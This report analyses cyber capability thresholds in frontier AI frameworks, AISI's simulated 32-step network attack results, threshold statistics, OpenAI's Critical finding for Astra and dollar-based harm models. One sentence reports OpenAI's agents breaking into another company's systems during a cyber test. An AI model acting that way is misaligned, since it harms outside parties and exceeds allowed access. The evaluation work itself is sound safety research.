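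OpenAI set the High threshold because automation could greatly increase the number of attacks of existing kinds. For Critical, it worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems. Neither threshold mentions the user's skill, so evaluators no longer have to decide who counts as a novice, but they do have to decide what "reasonably hardened" means and how many systems count as "many". Only half of each threshold concerns a complete operation, so a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting flaws without attacking a whole network.

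OpenAI was still using these wordings when it published Astra's system card on September 3, 2026, but Meta had already replaced its own. The first cyber outcome in Meta's original framework, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, was the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale environment protected by best practices, such as full patching and multi-factor login. This was perhaps the clearest end-to-end threshold any large developer had published. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "significantly updated" framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The corresponding outcome there is that a model makes it substantially easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack with mass casualties or heavy financial losses.

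The new wording covers more cases. The target now needs only the security typical of its kind, and the model needs only to "substantially contribute" to the break-in, at much lower cost or in much less time than attackers could manage without frontier AI. But it is harder to tell when the threshold has been met, because people can disagree about whether a model's contribution was substantial, while anyone running a test can see whether it took over a network. The new framework still includes end-to-end intrusion as one example of an ability that would make the outcome possible.

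Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes change less than the abilities of particular models, so thresholds based on outcomes should last longer. It tries to simulate the whole path to each outcome. However, it doesn't publish the full steps of its scenarios and has no fixed set of tests, so an outsider could not repeat the assessment.

### The Last Ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test whose results outsiders can at least compare across companies. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out breaking in.

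A program checks the model's progress against 32 milestones. Each attempt produces two results: the number of steps the model completed, and whether it completed all 32. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators tell the model whether it has finished the task but give no hints about partial progress. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting everything it reads and writes, including its reasoning.

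The table combines results from AISI with those that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

| Model | Release | Full completions | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0/10 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0/15 | 11 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0/10 | about 11 |
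| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0/10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2/10 or 3/10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3/10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | 6/10 | – |

GPT-5.5 has two scores because Anterola and colleagues took 2/10 from OpenAI's own report on the model, while AISI reported 3/10 in a later post in May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That post also contains the 6/10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial control systems, and no model had solved it before. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office-network sections.

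AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of what frontier models can do. The Cooling Tower result probably supports this, but the improvement on The Last Ones alone could easily be luck. If two equally able versions solved the range nine times in twenty attempts between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. A threshold should still specify which version of a model evaluators must test, because a developer may keep training it after the test.

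The Last Ones is an easier target than most well-run networks, since nobody is defending it and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. But requiring a model to complete the whole range may still be too strict, because a model that gets stuck after 28 of the 32 steps fails even if a person working with it might be able to do the other four. In the spying campaign that Anthropic found in 2025, people did 10–20% of the tactical work and a model did the rest. Anterola and colleagues note that no model from before 2026 completed the range, so a threshold based on full completion would not have covered whichever model the spies used.

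A threshold on completed operations therefore measures only what a model can do without human help. This suits OpenAI's concern about the number of attacks, which skilled attackers' time would no longer limit if models could work alone. It is less suited to the risk that a capable team could use a model to do most of an attack the team could not have managed otherwise. A developer concerned about such a team would need a lower threshold, perhaps based on the average number of steps the model completes.

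### Why the token budget matters

An attack on a network is a long series of actions. The model runs a command, reads the result, and decides what to try next. Every step uses tokens, including those that fail. A model with a larger token budget can explore more of the network and recover from more mistakes, so it tends to get further.

Anterola and colleagues, citing AISI's paper on The Last Ones, report gains of up to 59% on that range when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. The relationship is roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount of progress. Anterola and colleagues describe this as a rise in the probability of success, but the curves that AISI publishes show the average number of steps completed. A model could go from an average of 10 steps to 16 and still have almost no chance of finishing.

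AISI's collection of shorter tasks provides a clearer example. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Six of the tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of these on every attempt under the limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. An evaluator who saw only the limited results would have recorded a failure on a task the model could do reliably.

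This problem probably grows as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones, with budgets much larger than usual, by a factor of 10 to 1,000 on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Newer models generally did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next.

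If a threshold doesn't specify a budget, two evaluators can test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it has crossed it. The result then depends on the budget, which the developer usually chooses. The threshold also has to specify the harness, the software that lets the model act and records what it does. Limits on time or the number of actions can stop a model that would have kept making progress, and the resulting plateau looks just like a limit on the model's ability.

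A threshold that specifies the total number of tokens must also specify how they are divided among attempts. An evaluator could spend 100 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 10 million each. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its earlier changes. A cyber range is such an environment, so ten short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt.

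Fixing the budget has a drawback, because attackers can exceed it. As models get cheaper to run, an attacker with the same amount of money can exceed the test's limit by more each year. Models also differ in how much they get done with each token. OpenAI found Astra much more token-efficient than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Equal budgets are therefore fair for comparing models, but the same budget can represent different amounts of money or danger over time.

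McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of results across a wide range of budgets, since results at different budgets are informative about attackers with different amounts of money. A threshold could combine this curve with a fixed token limit. A model that completed the operation within 100 million tokens would cross the threshold, but a failure would be inconclusive if the curve was still rising at that point. Mythos Preview's curve was still rising when it reached the limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it.

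### A ladder of thresholds, and its statistics

Anterola and colleagues use The Last Ones in the most specific proposal for an end-to-end threshold so far. They want a minimum standard for all companies, in the form of a ladder. A model reaches the lowest rung when it completes the whole range at a rate "distinguishable from zero", using 100 million tokens, a fixed harness and a number of attempts chosen in advance. A model that reaches this rung must have stronger safeguards. Higher rungs cover finding software flaws without human help and, above that, breaking into hardened targets from start to finish.

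They prefer a threshold of any full completion to one set at a specific success rate, such as 5%, because someone would have to defend the number. The shift from no completions to some is easier to agree on, and they think it marks a real change in what models can do. They add that the first completions, by GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, came at the points where OpenAI and AISI had independently identified a meaningful threshold. This last argument is weak in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, two months before it released GPT-5.5, the first OpenAI model in their table with a full completion.

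The statistics of the lowest rung are a bigger problem. The proposal includes a confidence bound that is supposed to prevent the result from "turning on a single noisy draw". After the attempts, the evaluator calculates an exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) for the model's true success rate. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, the model would do at least as well as it did only 2.5% of the time. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. The model reaches the rung if the lower end is above zero.

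But the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in n attempts, it is:

lower bound = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

After one success, the lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.0025% for a thousand, but never zero. Requiring the bound to be above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one success, and adds no protection against chance.

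A success on a properly scored range does prove that the model can sometimes do the task, so the rule won't flag a model that has no chance at all. Luck matters for models that succeed occasionally. A model with a true success rate of p will succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives these figures:

| True success rate | Flagged in 10 attempts | Flagged in 30 attempts | Flagged in 100 attempts |
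|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time and stay below the threshold. If two models both succeed 5% of the time, the rule would flag one and not the other in nearly half of cases, and their developers would have different legal or voluntary duties only by chance.

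The table also shows that the proposal still involves choosing a success rate, in effect. With ten attempts, the rule has an even chance of flagging a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time. With a hundred attempts, it has an even chance of flagging one that succeeds 0.7% of the time. Fixing the number of attempts in advance stops the developer from choosing it after seeing the results, but whoever fixes it is still deciding how capable a model must be to get flagged. That decision needs as much justification as setting the success rate at 5% would.

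The zeros in the earlier table are also weaker evidence than they seem. Anterola and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.6 a success probability below 5%, but the exact interval for 0/10 goes up to 31%. They list 0/15 for Claude Opus 4.5, but AISI continued only five attempts to the full 100 million tokens, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%. Both models' true rates were probably much lower than these limits, given how few steps they completed on average, but we can't infer that from the completion counts alone.

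The threshold could instead require the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate to be above a chosen rate. If that rate were 5%, a model would need three successes in ten attempts, because the lower bound is 2.5% for two successes and 6.7% for three. GPT-5.5 would have crossed this threshold on AISI's count but not on OpenAI's. This version also requires strong evidence that a model is dangerous before anyone has to act, which seems backwards for a safety rule.

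A more cautious rule would use the upper bound and exempt a model only if the evidence rules out a success rate above some level. Ruling out 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out 5% takes 59. At 100 million tokens each, 59 attempts would use up to 5.9 billion tokens. That is a lot for an outside evaluator with a small budget, but a developer that can afford a frontier training run can afford it, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 2,000 times as many tokens.

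There is still a decent argument for setting the threshold at a single success, because attackers can try again. A model with a 5% success rate will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. If each attempt takes little effort and failures have no consequences, the difference between 5% and 50% matters less than the difference between zero and 5%. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the argument is stronger for attackers who can move on to a new target after each failure. The same argument supports running many more than ten attempts in a test, since a model with a 5% success rate will fail all ten more often than not.

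All ten attempts are on the same range, so these intervals cover how reliably a model can take over that network, but not how its success varies between networks. The first version of Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower, and a model might do much better or worse on a third range. More attempts on one range can't measure this variation, so a shared threshold would need several ranges, preferably including some that developers haven't seen.

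The higher rungs will also need new tests. AISI expects that ranges without defenders will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. That limitation matters less for the lowest rung than for a ranking, because a model that easily completes The Last Ones is above that rung no matter how easy the test has become.

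### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's decision about Astra is the main example of a developer applying its highest cyber threshold to a real model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, called Critical. OpenAI had concluded this the day before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On September 1, after 25 more days of testing, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

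Some of the evidence came from automated tests such as ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to produce a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. That doesn't mean that Astra succeeds on every attempt, because a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds completely. A model that succeeded half the time would get full credit for about 97% of the flaws. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in its training data.

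The company therefore built a new version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently, between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra fully exploited these at much higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. In the process, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. When the browser opened a file that Astra had prepared, the model could run commands on the computer running the browser. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These results are more informative than the benchmark scores because the targets were real and nobody had planted the flaws.

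The results of an outside evaluation were less clear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found previously unknown flaws in several targets, including a widely used database and a modern mobile device. On Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%, and it completed nine of them at least once. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

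OpenAI's Critical wording requires success against "hardened" systems, so the two assessments appear to conflict. They may have had different targets. In the browser challenge that Irregular describes, Astra broke into a browser with one of its main protections switched off, whereas OpenAI says the model escaped that protection in its own test. Irregular may also be using "fully hardened" in a stricter sense. OpenAI's framework doesn't define "hardened", and an outsider can't tell from the wording alone which result should decide the question.

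The finding also had little to do with complete operations. OpenAI based it on the first of the two ways to reach Critical, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and all the tests it describes in that announcement are of this kind. Irregular's scenarios come closer to the second way, but Irregular doesn't claim that they involved new strategies or hardened targets. The Astra case is good evidence that a company can apply a threshold without mentioning novices or experts, but it is weaker evidence for end-to-end tests, because OpenAI based its decision mainly on one important part of an attack.

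OpenAI acted on the threshold before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. On August 7, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer.

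Only part of this was a response to the threshold. OpenAI links the two-week pause to what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber test earlier in the summer. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, and made the Critical finding four days later.

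Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It never stopped all work on Astra, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. This is arguably consistent with the framework's wording, because OpenAI had been specifying new safeguards since August 7. But the company wrote the standard while deciding whether the model met the threshold, and then judged its own compliance.

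When OpenAI announced the finding, it also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In a test of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and that OpenAI would not give a release date. The company released the model two days later.

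## Setting the threshold by expected harm

When OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, the model stayed as capable as before, but fewer people could use those abilities in an attack. Restricting access can therefore affect whether a model exceeds a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, but not whether it exceeds a capability threshold.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than thresholds based on training compute or capabilities, because harm is what companies and regulators want to prevent. Compute and capabilities are only proxies for harm, so a threshold that uses them may apply to harmless models. The paper proposes stating how much risk is too much and working backwards from there. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise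 the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

Risk thresholds make different dangers comparable. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in one domain and a one-in-a-million chance in the other without realizing it. If it estimates both risks in deaths or dollars, it can see the mismatch. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company with a finished model to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

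### From a limit on harm to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should mainly be used to help set capability thresholds. A company first chooses a risk limit. It then builds a risk model, which describes the steps by which an ability could lead to harm. The company uses this model to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

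Suppose a company will accept at most $1 billion a year in extra expected harm from one type of attack. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victims $10 million. The company can then calculate how much the model may raise the criminals' success probability:

largest acceptable increase = $1 billion / (1,000 × $10 million) = 0.1

A model that raises the success probability by 10 percentage points would reach the limit, and evaluators would have to work out which test score corresponds to that increase. If access controls kept the model from the criminals behind half of the attempts, it could raise the success probability of the other half by 20 points before reaching the same limit. The right capability threshold therefore depends on the release condition, meaning who can use the model and how.

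Risks with the same expected harm can differ in important ways. A government would probably worry more about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion than about a certain loss of $1 billion, though the expected loss is the same. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators in other industries more often set several pairs of probability and severity than a single figure for expected harm, at least for deaths. They also recommend measuring the increase in harm in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

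### The comparison with aviation

Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The UK nuclear industry uses two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator generally has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

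These examples show that regulators can set numerical limits on very rare disasters, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could apply such limits to AI. Maritime regulators once borrowed a standard from aviation partly because of its "good statistical data", whereas there is little data on past AI incidents and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Unlike mechanical faults, attackers also look for ways around safeguards.

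Other industries have no standard number to copy either. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, which would involve difficult judgments about how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make those judgments, although companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model.

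Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise against basing decisions on them alone for now. They recommend that companies use the estimates as one consideration among several when setting capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. A company could also use a risk threshold directly without making it a strict rule. For instance, if the estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. Risk thresholds could play a larger part in decisions if the estimates improved.

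### Google DeepMind's wording

In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The biological threshold uses the same phrase. Anterola and colleagues classify the cyber threshold as based on outcomes, and point out that a model could meet OpenAI's High cybersecurity threshold, which concerns what the model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's.

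The wording refers to the right quantity but sets no limit on it. An evaluator would need to know how many deaths or dollars in damage count as "severe" and over what period to count them. Jackson and colleagues find that companies' cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities, even when they include other numbers. xAI, for example, defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which specifies the severity but not the acceptable probability of such an event. Two evaluators could agree completely about a model's abilities and still disagree about whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold. They would also need a method for estimating harm from test results.

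### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a research group that specializes in AI risk management, has developed such a method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
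3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total risk, including its uncertainty.

For each scenario, the calculation is:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success probability × damage per success

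The experts estimate each quantity separately, so they can see where they disagree. For instance, two experts may agree that AI will double the harm from ransomware, but one expects more attacks and the other expects a larger share of attacks to succeed, which would call for different defenses. Someone can also check a numerical prediction later, whereas it is hard to show that a prediction of "significant" harm was wrong.

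*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The baselines come from incident reports, case studies and expert review. The key risk indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests hacking on 40 real software flaws.

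Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The scenario had ten quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI ability, so a full set would be 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated everything again.

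This is too slow to repeat for every scenario, so the researchers also used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had it answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. The estimates of AI's effect in the other eight scenarios came from the simulated experts.

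The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws to show how uncertainty in each quantity affects the total. For each draw, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly harm. Using one expert per draw preserves any connection between that expert's answers, such as a tendency to be pessimistic about everything. Many draws together form a distribution, which a company can use to estimate, for example, the probability that yearly harm will exceed $1 billion.

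In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of late 2025 caused more expected harm than attackers without it. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. Expected harm rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every task in both sets of tests. No model was close to this at the time, but Anterola and colleagues put the top Cybench score at about 93% by July 2026. AI did not consistently help low-skill attackers more than high-skill ones. In some scenarios it mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly made them more successful or more damaging.

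Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical reason for the fall. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attacks, they calculate the average as:

average = (minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6

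If the best guess is 2 attacks a year and the limits are 1 and 20, the average is about 4.8. If a simulated expert keeps that best guess but narrows the limits to 1 and 4, the average falls to about 2.2. The estimated harm falls by more than half even though the expert doesn't expect AI to make the attackers any less effective. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline ranges, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

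The human and simulated experts also gave different totals for the one scenario they both estimated. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher. A company with a limit between the two totals would have to decide which group to believe. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

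Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose basing risk thresholds on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities and how they affect one another. SaferAI already draws each of its scenarios as a simple network of this kind, but the Berkeley proposal would use larger networks, combine more types of evidence, and update the whole network as new evidence arrived. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can write expert-quality phishing messages, and that a phishing campaign succeeds 30% of the time with such messages and 10% of the time without them. The overall success probability is 14%. If new tests raise the chance of this ability to 80%, the success probability rises to 26%, and the network updates the estimate of harm accordingly. An analyst can also work backwards to find which changes would be most likely to push the risk over a limit.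 However, someone has to keep revising the network as attacks change, there may not be enough data to fill it in, and people still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

### A calculation for cyberattacks

SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Anterola and colleagues drop this assumption in their July 2026 estimate of how much harm a model would cause under different release conditions. Their example is Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed AISI's simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

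The calculation starts from a world without AI-enabled attacks, in which cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. That figure comes from GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which combines about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in spending on defense. GovAI's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, and for each type they estimate:

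added harm = baseline attempts × proportion of extra attempts × success probability × harm per success

The table gives their figures for a model that anyone can use through a public interface.

| Type of attack | Baseline attempts a year | Extra attempts | Success probability of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 0.12 | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
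| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 0.12 | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 0.20 | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, small companies | 500,000 | 10% | 0.30 | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 0.60 | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 0.60 | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four more advanced types | about 3,300 in total | 2–5% | 0.001–0.01 | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
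| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

For phishing, 20% of 80 million is 16 million extra attempts. If 12% succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The four types of low-skill attack at the top of the table account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total.

Anterola and colleagues also show how an evaluator could build up a success probability from the stages of an attack. If every stage has to succeed, the probability of the whole attack is the product of the stage probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. For an attack on a company's network, they use:

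0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

These are the probabilities of getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher permissions, moving through the network, collecting data, extracting it and profiting from it. Reconnaissance is left out and assumed always to succeed. Some stages have more than one route, and the attacker needs only one to work. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw independently works 40% of the time, the probability of getting in is 1 − (0.70 × 0.60), or 58%.

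For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues base the $67.9 billion total on 0.60 rather than the product of 0.084. They took 0.60 directly from Mythos Preview's results on the simulated network, which had no defenders. They acknowledge that the two figures estimate the same quantity and differ about sevenfold. With 0.084, attacks on large companies would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion, and the total would be about $52 billion.

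### How much access a company can allow

To account for release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a measure of exposure, which is 1 for public access. They estimate exposure from the share of attackers who can get access, how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave intact, how quickly attackers can use the model and how often monitoring misses them, plus an allowance for leaks. The estimates differ by type of attacker. Identity checks might exclude nearly all amateur criminals, for example, but a foreign intelligence service could pose as a legitimate customer.

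| Release condition | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | less than $0.01 billion |

The authors compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. To stay below it, a company would have to reduce exposure to:

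$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5% of public access

The company would then need to show an auditor evidence that vetting, monitoring and its other safeguards together remove about 98.5% of the exposure, rather than just say that it vets its users. This is probably the most useful part of the calculation, because it turns a limit on harm into a requirement for safeguards. The exact percentage is much less certain, because it depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime. The company could allow about 7.4% of the exposure from public access if that cost is $100 billion a year, but only about 0.74% if it is $1 trillion.

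The estimate for vetted access is well below the limit, but it depends on exposure figures that Anterola and colleagues chose without citing evidence. If vetting let through a little over three times as much misuse as they assume, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. They therefore treat the figures as targets to audit and don't claim that any company's current safeguards meet them.

### What the total depends on

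Most of the other inputs, including the number of extra attempts and most of the success probabilities, are also the authors' own guesses, offered as illustrations. The authors chose the split among the ten types of attack to add up to the $500 billion baseline, so the large share of low-skill attacks is an assumption. The main inputs from elsewhere are the $500 billion total, the test results for Mythos Preview, and the stage probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware model. GovAI's baseline also counts $100 billion of defense spending as a cost of cybercrime, and the calculation spreads this over successful attacks as if it were damage.

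The total also leaves out how AI helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues think this matters most for phishing and other low-skill attacks, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defenses canceled half the added harm from these attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they canceled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues conclude that public access would exceed the $1 billion limit even under this generous assumption.

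That conclusion is less secure than it looks because nearly all of the $18.25 billion depends on the success probability of 0.60. With the stage-by-stage figure of 0.084, the total would be about $2.8 billion. If the baseline were also at the low end of GovAI's interval, it would be about $0.55 billion, below the limit. This combination may be unlikely, but the authors or their sources consider each assumption plausible.

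Other choices make the total too low. The calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible and assumes that existing attackers do no better. If the people behind the 80 million baseline phishing attempts also used the model, and their success probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12, they would cause another $16 billion in harm. The same change across all six types of attack listed separately in the table would add $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion. The estimate of extra attempts could also be far too low, because a model that attacks without human help could make many more attempts than human criminals have time for.

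The total also depends surprisingly little on the result of the cyber test. Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion for a model that completes the simulated attack 60% of the time, $55.9 billion for one that does so 20% of the time and $49.9 billion for one that never does. All three estimates are far above $1 billion, so a threshold for public release based on them would treat the models alike. This is because the calculation assumes that all three models help equally with phishing and fraud. That could be correct, since a model can write a convincing email without being able to take over a corporate network. But it means that the threshold would depend mostly on guesses about low-skill attacks and very little on the ability that the evaluators measured.

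Anterola and colleagues do not use the total as a threshold. The lowest threshold they propose is any full completion of the simulated attack, and they say it would still apply even if the harm figures changed. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, although Anterola and colleagues' harm estimate does more to explain the capability threshold than to set it. They don't calculate a total for biological weapons because the evidence is too limited.

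### Yearly totals and single disasters

The comparison with $1 billion is also flawed because SB 53 uses that figure for damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for millions of attacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the legal figure only to give a sense of scale. A model could cause $1 billion in harm through 100,000 phishing attacks that each cause $10,000 in damage, none of which would come close to the legal definition of a catastrophe.

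The calculation gives some information about incidents costing more than $1 billion. Only two types of attack have an average cost above that level: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and attacks on a whole country's systems, at $10 billion. On the paper's figures, the model would cause about 0.0026 extra successes a year across the two types, or roughly one every 380 years. Attacks through suppliers, which cost $500 million on average, would succeed about once every three years. Some of these might exceed $1 billion, but the calculation can't show how many because it uses only an average cost for each type.

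A regulator therefore has to decide whether the threshold should limit total yearly harm or the probability of a very damaging incident, because a model could exceed one limit and stay well within the other. The first limit would mainly restrict models that make ordinary cybercrime cheaper, and the second would mainly restrict models that could help cause a disaster.

### The computer-worm study

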